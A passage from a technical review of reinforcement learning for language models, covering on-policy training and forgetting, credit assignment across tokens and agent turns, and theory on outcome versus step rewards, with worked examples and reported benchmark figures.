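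The proof assumes that the difference in reward between two responses determines the probability that one is preferred, as in the reward-model loss, and that the judge makes no systematic errors. The policy's log-probabilities must be linear in a fixed set of features, up to normalisation, and the target must belong to this family. The target's responses must vary enough to reveal every parameter, and coverage must improve steadily as the policy approaches the target. Neural networks do not meet the linearity condition. The batch-size condition matters more in practice, because a model that almost never writes a good response has an enormous $C$, and fresh sampling alone doesn't help. Kim and colleagues show that mixing in a carefully designed fixed data set removes the dependence on $C$ and reduces the number of rounds to two.

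In their test with Llama 3 8B, three on-policy rounds raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. The on-policy model was still behind after the first round, at 39.8%, so its lead came from the later rounds, as the theory predicts.

The theory does not explain why shuffled online data failed in Tang and colleagues' experiment. The shuffled set included the later responses, which had better coverage, so a perfect optimiser should have learned as much from it as from the same data in its original order. The set did work when the policy imitated the better response of each pair. This suggests that the set contained the necessary information, and that order affects how the pairwise loss behaves during optimisation.

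### Does on-policy training forget less?

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised training on the same prompts. They tried dozens of settings for each method and plotted the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new ability improved, the old ones stayed almost unchanged with GRPO but declined with supervised training, most sharply in mathematics.

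Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moves the model. In a small experiment, a network labelled images of digits, and any label with the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.1 and the odd digits 0.3 in total. Removing the odd digits and rescaling raises "4" to 0.86 and "8" to 0.14. The resulting policy is always correct and has a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original. A supervised data set might instead label every such image "8", which is also always correct but gives a divergence of 2.30. On-policy training reweights what the model already does, so it tends towards the nearer solution. They prove this for policy gradients under idealised conditions.

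In the digit experiment, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. For the language models it explained 71%. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. GRPO both trains on fresh samples and penalises wrong answers, and a comparison on the science task showed that the fresh samples made the difference. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also penalised wrong answers behaved like supervised training.

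Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, with larger gaps. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in percentage points, where a negative loss is a small improvement. The supervised data came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

| New task | Supervised: gain / loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain / loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
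| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it, so here too the data did not have to be fully fresh. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned the new task faster with supervised training, but that this training disrupted more of the circuits that served the old tasks.

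If speed is part of the problem, slower supervised training should cause less forgetting, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that it does. On general knowledge, the worst case in the table, supervised training with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use task, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on the old ones.

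Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answers and a copy that has seen the demonstration supplies the target probabilities. With both methods tuned for gain and retention, self-distillation and supervised training performed similarly on science and tool use. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Poor tuning thus explains much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons, but probably not all of it, since *RL's Razor* had compared the best trade-offs over many settings. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning itself in only one setting.

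On-policy training can also cause forgetting because the changing model determines which tasks and answers it learns from. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. In a coding test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its best level with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. Final accuracy was 53.2% with the original order and 57.0% with the shuffled one. A live run can't use answers the model hasn't written yet, but it can replay old ones. When Shen and colleagues mixed earlier successes into ordinary reinforcement learning, the models forgot less and final accuracy was similar or higher.

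## Credit assignment: which token or turn earned the reward

Even with fresh rollouts, the model gets a single pass or fail at the end for everything it did. In the online shop example, it receives one reward of 1 for all five turns, from opening the first file to submitting. Yang and colleagues define credit assignment as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for the reward.

### Three meanings of credit

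Researchers use the word "credit" for three quantities. One is the change in the predicted chance of success after an action. Suppose the chance of a successful repair, judged from the transcript, is 0.30 at the start, 0.35 after the model opens `basket.py`, 0.50 after it opens `shipping.py`, 0.80 after the edit and 0.90 after the tests pass. The edit gets a credit of 0.30 and the test run gets 0.10.

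Another is a causal contrast between the action and an alternative. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang defines it as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid z, a\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}\left[R \mid z, a'\right]$$

Here $z$ is the complete state before the action, including the files, and $q$ is the distribution of alternatives. Both branches must continue with the same policy and the same scoring. Averaging $\Delta$ over the states that fit the transcript gives the advantage if $q$ is the policy itself, and a different number otherwise. In the example, the test run raised the predicted success by 0.10 because it showed that the repair was good. But it did not change the repair, which would also have passed if the model had submitted it at once, so the contrast with submitting is zero.

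Credit can also mean a heuristic score, such as a judge's rating of each step. CARL, a method from 2025, trains only on actions where the policy's entropy is high. In the CARL paper's own tests, it matched training on all actions with 72% fewer gradient updates. Zhang points out that high entropy shows the model was undecided but doesn't show that the decision mattered.

### Uniform credit and its noise

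*ProAS* (2026) calls GRPO's uniform credit, one advantage for every token of a rollout, a "systematic limitation", and Zhang argues that the learning signal collapses when a task has many turns. To test these claims, take a task of 100 turns in which only the choice at turn 3 affects the reward. With $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$ and a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the action, the expected update at turn $t$ is

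$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(Q(h_t,a_t)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The first step averages over everything that happens after the action. The second replaces $b$ with the value of the history, which the baseline proof allows. Uniform credit therefore gives the same expected update as using each action's exact advantage. At turns 1 and 2 the action does not change the chance of success, and from turn 4 onward the outcome is already settled. The advantage, and therefore the expected update, is zero at all 99 of these turns.

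In any single rollout, those 99 turns still get an update. Suppose each turn is a choice between two equally likely actions, with its own logit, and $b = 0.5$. Turn 3 always contributes 0.25, since the right action gives 0.5 × 0.5 and the wrong one gives −0.5 × −0.5. Every other turn contributes 0.25 or −0.25 at random. Averaged over $N$ rollouts, these random contributions have a combined length of about $0.25\sqrt{99/N}$. Averaging 99 rollouts reduces this noise to the size of the signal, while a ten-turn task needs only nine. In a real network the turns share weights, so the noise also disturbs the choice at turn 3.

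The batch must therefore grow in proportion to the number of turns. Wei and colleagues derive a bound with the same linear growth for rewards between 0 and 1, provided that the true gradient does not shrink on longer tasks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) gets this rate by assuming that the contributions of different turns are roughly uncorrelated, and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the accumulation to a random walk. The linear rate also fits the experiments on terminal tasks, in which GRPO nearly caught up with PPO once the batches were large.

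Some papers describe a steeper decline. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse with 100 turns, but later in the same survey rejects any general multiplier based on length alone. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the ratio as the expected update divided by its standard deviation. By that definition, the ratio in the 100-turn example is about ten times worse than in a task with one irrelevant turn, and the factor of 100 applies to the variance. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance of the return can grow exponentially with task length. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, because its variance never exceeds 0.25.

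The chance of success can shrink exponentially as the number of steps grows. *h1* (2025) finds that, when every step in a chain must be right, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of samples times the probability of completing the chain. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, that probability is 35% for 10 steps and 0.5% for 50. Uniform credit can fail on such a task, but mainly because successes are rare, and dividing the reward more finely does little for a batch that contains no reward.

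The proof also requires that the baseline and the weighting not depend on the sampled actions, a condition that training software for agents often breaks. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO that averages the reward over turns instead of rollouts and averages the update over all tokens. A rollout that retries a tool several times and then fails counts more heavily in both averages. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on mathematics rose and then fell below that of a reference model without tools, while more and more tool calls failed to execute. The advantages on tool-call tokens had a negative sum in most batches, and weighting by length turned a positive sum negative in 73.6% of them.

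The sum can be negative even when the update is unbiased. When success is unlikely from some state, every action taken there gets a negative score on average, and these scores cancel in the expected update. But they cancel exactly only if the condition holds, and here it does not. The paper's remedy is to add a constant to the advantages of tool-call tokens so that their mean is no longer negative. Together with two other changes, this raised this model's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points.

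### Critics and extra rollouts

A critic that predicts the value of each state allows each action to have its own credit. The basic quantity is the temporal difference, the change in prediction plus any reward received on the way:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which dates from 2015, adds the later differences with decreasing weight:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

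With $\lambda = 0$, the credit depends entirely on the critic's predictions before and after the action. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the credit is the final reward minus the prediction before the action. This avoids errors in later predictions but includes all the noise from later events. The table applies the formula to the shop example, using the chances of success given earlier as the critic's predictions.

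| Turn | Prediction before it | Uniform credit | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open `basket.py` | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Open `shipping.py` | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Edit the line | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Run the tests | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Submit | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on whether a step is a token or a turn. The model writes 190 tokens after its first turn. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 per token, the last temporal difference reaches the first turn with a weight of 0.00006, so the outcome influences that turn almost entirely through the critic's predictions. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 per turn, the weight is 0.41.

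GAE needs a trained critic but no additional rollouts. VinePPO (2025) does the reverse. From a partial response $h_t$, the model writes $K$ new continuations, and their average reward estimates the value:

$$\hat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

In Zhang's account, the advantage is the final reward minus this estimate. Yang and colleagues describe such advantages as unbiased, but Zhang notes that feeding the same text back into a model does not always restore its exact internal state, so the estimate is unbiased only for the restarted process. For an agent, the environment also has to return to its earlier state. VinePPO outperformed PPO in its paper's own tests on two sets of math problems.

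The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Assigning credit within a single attempt at the 100-turn task, with nine continuations from every turn, would take 900 partial rollouts, equivalent to about 450 complete ones. The same computation could instead produce 450 attempts with uniform credit, which would reduce the noise in that example to about half the signal. Later methods therefore branch at fewer points. SPO, for example, estimates values only at the boundaries between segments of a solution. AgentPRM, which trains a turn-level critic with GAE, reported eight times the sample efficiency of a critic trained on labels from such continuations.

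### Dividing up the final reward

RUDDER (2019) trains a network on finished rollouts to predict the return from any part of the sequence. The credit for step $t$ is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1})$$

The formula resembles a temporal difference, but the network learns from final returns instead of from its own later predictions. SPA-RL (2025) uses a small network in the same way to estimate an agent's progress, which adds little computation.

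Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid training a predictor. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the correct answer is, given the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A search that reduces $d$ from 2 to 1 earns 0.69, and a redundant search that leaves it unchanged earns nothing. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless calls to the rollout. In practice, Tao and colleagues spread the credit over neighbouring turns, because one search may only list the page that a later call opens. The credits then no longer add up to exactly $\log(d_0/d_T)$. They also keep GRPO's advantage for the final outcome.

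TRACE needs one extra pass of the frozen model over each rollout and a known answer for every training question. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, it raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 7.2% to 35.6%. The baseline is the untrained model, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from TRACE's credit assignment rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

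Luck also affects all of these differences. If a search engine lists the right page first, the query gets credit that it might not earn in another rollout. Such luck averages out over many rollouts, but it adds noise to each one.

### Looking back from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, asks how much more probable an action becomes once the outcome is known. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

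$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

From the state "17 × 24 = 40", the model writes "8" 70% of the time, and every successful rollout contains it, so the ratio is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Multiplying the ratio by the state's value of 0.7 gives $Q = 1$, and subtracting the value gives the advantage of 0.3 again. Hindsight credit is another way to compute the advantage when the probabilities are exact.

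The numerator is hard to estimate. HCAPO (2026) gives the language model the outcome and has it score the action again, but divides by the average score in the rollout instead of the action's original probability. An action that was already likely before the outcome was known can therefore get a high score whether or not it contributed. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) includes the original probability by scoring each action with and without the final observation in the context, then reweighting the return by the ratio of the two scores. This takes extra forward passes but no new rollouts. However, scoring an action with the outcome in the context does not necessarily give its true frequency among successes, and *RELACE* describes its weights as a measure of relevance, not of causal contribution. If a failed rollout has a reward of 0, its reweighted return is also 0, whatever the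 ratio.

Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened without an action:

$$c_t = R(\tau) - \hat R(\tau_{\setminus t})$$

C3 (2026) replaces turn $t$ with a default action and has a language model estimate the result. The estimate depends on that model and on the choice of default. If the software can restore the environment to its state before turn $t$, it can instead run both the original action and the default from there. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward between the two branches is then an unbiased estimate of the causal contrast. This requires at least one new partial rollout for each turn studied.

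Removing one turn at a time counts some contributions twice. If a repair requires both opening `shipping.py` and making the edit, removing either one loses the whole reward. Each then gets a credit of 1, although there is only one unit of reward to share. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each half. It averages a turn's contribution over all the orders in which the turns could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

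Here $N$ is the set of $n$ turns and $v(S)$ is the reward that the turns in $S$ would earn without the others. Computing the average exactly requires $2^n$ of these rewards, or 32 for five turns and over a million for twenty. SCAR (2025) applies the idea to segments of written reasoning and estimates the average by sampling. For an agent, many of these subsets make little sense, because the agent chose later commands based on what earlier ones revealed. Zhang rates the evidence for both C3 and SCAR as limited.

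### A language model as critic

A language model can also read a rollout and judge its steps, which has no close counterpart in classical reinforcement learning. In CAPO (2025), the model critiques each step of its own solution, and the software turns the critiques into rewards. This needs no second network, but the model may overrate its own work. SWEET-RL (2025) trains a separate critic that sees the reference answer. Zhang considers both methods predictions or heuristics until someone checks them against real alternative rollouts.

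*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own notes to judge which turns earned the reward. When the transcript grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. In successful rollouts, the cited turns get a bonus to their advantage. Because a model could cite everything, the method compares citations across attempts at the same question. It increases the bonus if several successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and removes it if a failed rollout cites one too. Turns cited repeatedly, but only in failed rollouts, get a larger penalty.

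The method beat the strongest reinforcement learning baseline on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had 83 questions, so a gain of 8.5 points is about seven questions.

### Credit for turns

Agents face the problem at two levels: which turn mattered, and which tokens within it. ArCHer (2024) handles them separately. Its critic learns the action value $Q(h_t, a_t)$ of a complete turn by moving its prediction towards

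$$r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1})$$

and it can learn from stored rollouts of older policies. The token-level policy then uses the critic's value as the reward for the turn. In the shop example, credit has to travel across five turns instead of 230 tokens. According to Zhang, ArCHer's experiments showed PPO failing to learn effective multi-turn behaviour from a single reward per rollout, while the two-level method succeeded.

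GiGPO (2025) extends GRPO's comparison of attempts to individual turns and needs no critic. It looks for turns in different attempts that start from the same state, and compares the discounted returns $G$ that follow:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega\,\frac{G_{i,t} - \mathrm{mean}(G)}{\mathrm{std}(G)}$$

Here $A_i$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, the mean and standard deviation are computed over turns that start from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the local comparison. Suppose three of eight attempts in an online shop reach the same results page. Two open the right product and succeed, and the third opens a different product and fails. The comparison reflects the effect of that click and of anything that differed afterwards.

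GiGPO reuses existing rollouts, so it adds almost no computation, but a state that appears only once contributes no local credit. Two identical pages can also belong to sessions with different baskets, in which case they are not the same state. *BLPO* (2026) refines the comparison by pooling the returns of equivalent actions, so that two wordings of one command get the same local advantage.

In its developers' tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO achieved 90.2% success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, the success rates were 75.2% and 66.1%. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on other tasks and found mixed results. On a visual version of Sokoban, GiGPO solved 63.8% of puzzles and GRPO 28.7% when the reward came only at the end. With denser rewards, GiGPO solved 47.7% and GRPO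 60.9%.

Small differences are hard to interpret when baseline scores are copied from earlier papers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.4% on ALFWorld, 5.5 points above the 90.9% for GiGPO that Chakrabarti and Indurthi took from another paper. Chen and colleagues list GiGPO at 86.1% for the same model size, using the score from the original GiGPO paper. The two GiGPO scores differ by 4.8 points, almost as much as RELACE's reported gain.

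### Turn and token credit together

In October 2026, two groups published nearly the same formula for combining the levels:

$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \beta\left(A_{t,i}^{\text{token}} - \overline{A}_t^{\text{token}}\right)$$

The credit given to a turn's tokens averages to the turn's advantage, and the second term only shifts credit among them. Suppose the edit in the shop example has a turn advantage of 0.38 and consists of three tokens with token advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.3, so with $\beta = 1$ the tokens get credits of 0.58, 0.18 and 0.38.

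In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtain both terms from one critic. In over 2,000 rollouts of a search agent, they found that differences between turns typically accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a rollout. Their method, MPO, therefore runs GAE across turns with $\lambda = 0.8$ and separately within each turn with $\lambda = 0.95$. VETTA instead gives the critic two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens, and trains each on its own target.

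The table compares the success rates (in per cent) of both methods with those of GRPO and the best critic-based method that assigns credit at only one level.

| Method and task | Model size | GRPO | Best critic at one level | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion | 39.3 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| MPO, BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion | 41.8 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| MPO, Automation Bench | 4 billion | 4.3 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
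| VETTA, Sokoban with a final reward | 3 billion | 28.7 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| VETTA, ScienceWorld | 7 billion | 38.1 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

On the last three rows, a critic at one level provides most of the improvement over GRPO. The token term still mattered on the search tasks, although most of the variation in value was between turns. Without that term, MPO's score on BrowseComp-Plus with the smaller model fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, only a point above PPO. Part of MPO's lead also comes from a change in how it corrects for outdated rollouts, since it scored 45.7% with PPO's usual correction.

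Subtracting the mean of the token term was important. On WebShop, VETTA with a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a variant that simply added the two advantages. A model trained with only turn credit and a matching critic reached 68.0%.

Within each comparison, the methods that the researchers trained themselves had the same number of updates, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. MPO's critic adds computation to every update. Chen and colleagues reduced this extra computation by keeping only the first two of the critic's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, to roughly 4% of each training step, and success rates went up.

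### How far to trust the reported gains

Zhang collected 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and checked the full text of 42 for the controls needed for a fair comparison.

| Control | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Compared with a method that gives uniform credit or uses whole rollouts | 40 |
| Tested the effect of removing the credit method | 39 |
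| Matched model, data and budget in full | 19 |
| Matched them in part | 21 |
| Gave a direct figure for the added computation | 21 |
| Repeated the training | 10 |
| Repeated only the evaluation | 7 |
| Reported no uncertainty at all | 21 |

Almost every paper has a relevant baseline, but fewer than half show that the method and the baseline had the same resources. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training, compared with nine of the 27 agent papers. The 42 papers were not a random sample, so the proportions may differ in the rest of the field. Zhang removed an earlier compilation of gains from the survey because the experiments differed too much to rank the methods.

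The autumn papers have similar weaknesses. Ren and colleagues trained once per setting, chose the best checkpoint and evaluated it five times. Chen and colleagues report variation on three of their four benchmarks, measured over three rounds of sampling from one trained model. Neither procedure measures how much a second training run would differ. Agent training runs sometimes collapse, as RAGEN's did in the echo trap, so even a wide gap could reflect one bad baseline run. MPO's lead is more credible than any single figure because it held on all nine measures at both model sizes, although several margins were under a point.

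None of the surveyed papers systematically tests whether, under a fixed budget, many rollouts with uniform credit work better than fewer rollouts with finer credit. Zhang expects finer credit to become the better choice as tasks get longer.

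## One reward at the end or one per step: what theory says about the difference

The methods in the last section divide up a reward that arrives at the end. Developers can instead collect a reward at every step, from a person or a second model. Intuitively, this should make learning easier, because a rollout of five turns yields five numbers instead of one, and the rewards for a failed repair in the online shop show whether the agent opened the wrong file or made the wrong edit. Theorists make this intuition precise by studying sample complexity, the number of rollouts the best possible algorithm needs to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

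### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a fixed data set in which each rollout carries only its total reward $R$. Their method looks for a step reward function whose sums match the recorded totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{\text{rollouts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in a rollout. The method fits $\hat r$ on half of the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With $n$ rollouts, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

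$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

where $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, and a logarithmic factor depends on the number of candidate reward functions.

$C$ compares single steps, not whole rollouts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, the state is just the step number, and the recorded policy chose at random. A new policy that makes the same 20 choices in every rollout has $C = 2$, although only about one in a million recorded rollouts matches all 20.

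This works even though errors in $\hat r$ can cancel within a rollout, as when $\hat r$ is too high early and too low later but the total still matches. In a Markov process, what happens before a given state and what happens after it are independent once the state is known, so the variances of the errors before and after that state add up. The total can therefore match in nearly every rollout only if both errors are almost constant at each commonly visited state, and constant errors also cancel under a new policy.

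The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data cover every policy the final algorithm might return. A more cautious version needs the data to cover only the best policy. For language models, the main obstacle is how the state is defined. If the state is the text so far, the last state contains the whole rollout, and $C$ in the example rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to DPO. The result is more useful when different rollouts reach the same state, as when two agents edit files in a different order and end up with identical repositories. The reward function would then have to depend on the files instead of the transcript.

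### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how many rollouts a fixed dataset needs when it records only total rewards and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With good coverage, on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts are enough, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Their hard case has one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from compressing $H$ rewards into one label. Uniform credit had a similar linear factor in the last section, but that was a property of one estimator, while this bound applies to every algorithm.

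Learning from one reward at the end can take far more rollouts when that reward is not a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose a rollout earns 1 only when every step is right, as in a proof that a single error would invalidate. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm may then need on the order of $2^H$ rollouts, even with $C \le 2$. Similarly, a random attempt at a combination lock with 20 two-way switches has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, and all failures look alike. If each switch clicked when set correctly, a handful of attempts would be enough.

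Many tasks for language models have this all-or-nothing form. But the bound applies to data from a policy that almost never succeeds, and a pretrained model's attempts are far from random. Ren and Xie also identify outcomes between these extremes, for which the number of samples needed stays polynomial because different step rewards still produce noticeably different outcomes.

### Exploring with outcome rewards alone

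An online learner can choose which rollouts to collect, so its difficulty depends on the environment and not on a given data set. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty by coverability:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{h,\pi,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how poorly the best possible data distribution $\mu$ covers the policy it covers worst. If the learner considers only $N$ policies, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most $N$, because each policy supplies $1/N$ of the data in an equal mixture of their rollouts. In the 20-step example, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 2 when the state is the step number, but about a million when the state is the text so far and any policy is allowed.

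Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the value and reward functions it considers. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the bound by eight, and a comparable algorithm with step rewards saves only a factor of about $H$. The proof assumes that the considered functions include the true ones, and that a richer set can represent every one-step update of a value function.

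In each round, the algorithm picks a value function $f$ and a reward model $R$ together by maximising

$$\lambda f(s_1) - L_{\text{value}}(f,R) - L_{\text{reward}}(R)$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ measures how badly $R$ predicts the observed totals. $L_{\text{value}}$ measures how far $f$ is from satisfying the rule that an action's value equals its reward plus the best value available afterwards. The term $\lambda f(s_1)$ adds optimism. Among choices of $R$ and $f$ that fit the data about equally well, the algorithm picks the one that predicts the highest return from the start, and then acts on it. Either the prediction is correct and the policy is good, or the new rollouts contradict it. To find where in the rollout an error lies, the algorithm also runs the new policy for only the first $h$ steps, for each $h$, and uses a fixed policy for the remaining steps.

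Chen and colleagues use a two-step task to show that fitting the reward model before exploring can fail. The first step always earns 0.20. At the second step, action A earns 0.20 and action B earns 0.19. A rival model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. Both models predict the correct total of 0.39 after B, so a learner that has seen only B may settle on the rival. It then keeps choosing B and never observes the total of 0.40 after A that would refute the rival. Choosing the reward model and value function together avoids this failure, because the true model's highest predicted total is 0.40, while the rival's is 0.39.

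PPO and GRPO have no optimism step and explore only through random sampling, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

### A two-step problem that defeats outcome rewards

Chen and colleagues also construct a task in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse. A secret direction $v$ is one of a large set of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most $b = 1-\varepsilon$. The learner picks a vector $a$ from the set, and its choice becomes the next state. The two steps have expected rewards

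$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\max(\langle a,v\rangle - b,\,0) + \langle a,v\rangle + 1\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\right]$$

The second reward tells the learner how close its guess was, as in a game of hot and cold. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts are therefore enough. In the total, however, the $\langle a,v\rangle$ terms cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(\langle a,v\rangle - b,\,0)$$

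This equals 2/3 for every wrong guess, however close, so a learner that sees only totals has to try the vectors one by one. With $\varepsilon = 1/3$, the set can contain $1.5^{d/2}$ vectors, or about 640 million for $d = 100$.

The problem has only two steps and known transitions, so neither a long horizon nor an unknown environment causes the difficulty. The difficulty is also consistent with the upper bound, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ here equals the number of vectors. Step rewards avoid this dependence on the number of vectors because they vary linearly with the guess.

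Language tasks resemble this construction in that a nearly correct proof and a hopeless one can both score 0, so the outcome doesn't show which was closer. But the exact cancellation is artificial, because opening the right file doesn't normally cause an equal loss later. The construction also comes with informative step rewards, whereas for a proof someone has to build them. The result therefore shows how much an informative step reward could help, but not that one is available.

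### When the record cannot settle an action's effect

All these theorems assume that the learner observes the true state. Zhang's example of a hidden coin, mentioned earlier, shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose a technician restarts a machine when a warning light is off and replaces a cable when it is on. Each case occurs half the time, every repair succeeds, and the log omits the light. Two different worlds would produce this log:

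| Light | Recorded action | World 1: the other action would | World 2: the other action would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Restart, success | Succeed | Fail |
| On | Replace cable, success | Fail | Succeed |

In World 1, replacing the cable always works and restarting works half the time, so replacing is better by 0.5. In World 2, replacing the cable is worse by 0.5.

Adding the light to the log would not show which world is real, because the technician never tried the other action in either case. Restoring the state would show it. With a copy of the machine in each condition, one could run both actions from the same starting point, and the average difference would be +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which world is real. A judge who labels steps by reading the transcript has the same problem, however detailed the labels are.

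### Process reward models

In practice, step rewards usually come from a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step given the prompt and the steps before it. Its training labels can come from human annotators, as in the PRM800K data set of mathematical solutions, or from sampling. Math-Shepherd samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM uses a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the number of continuations.

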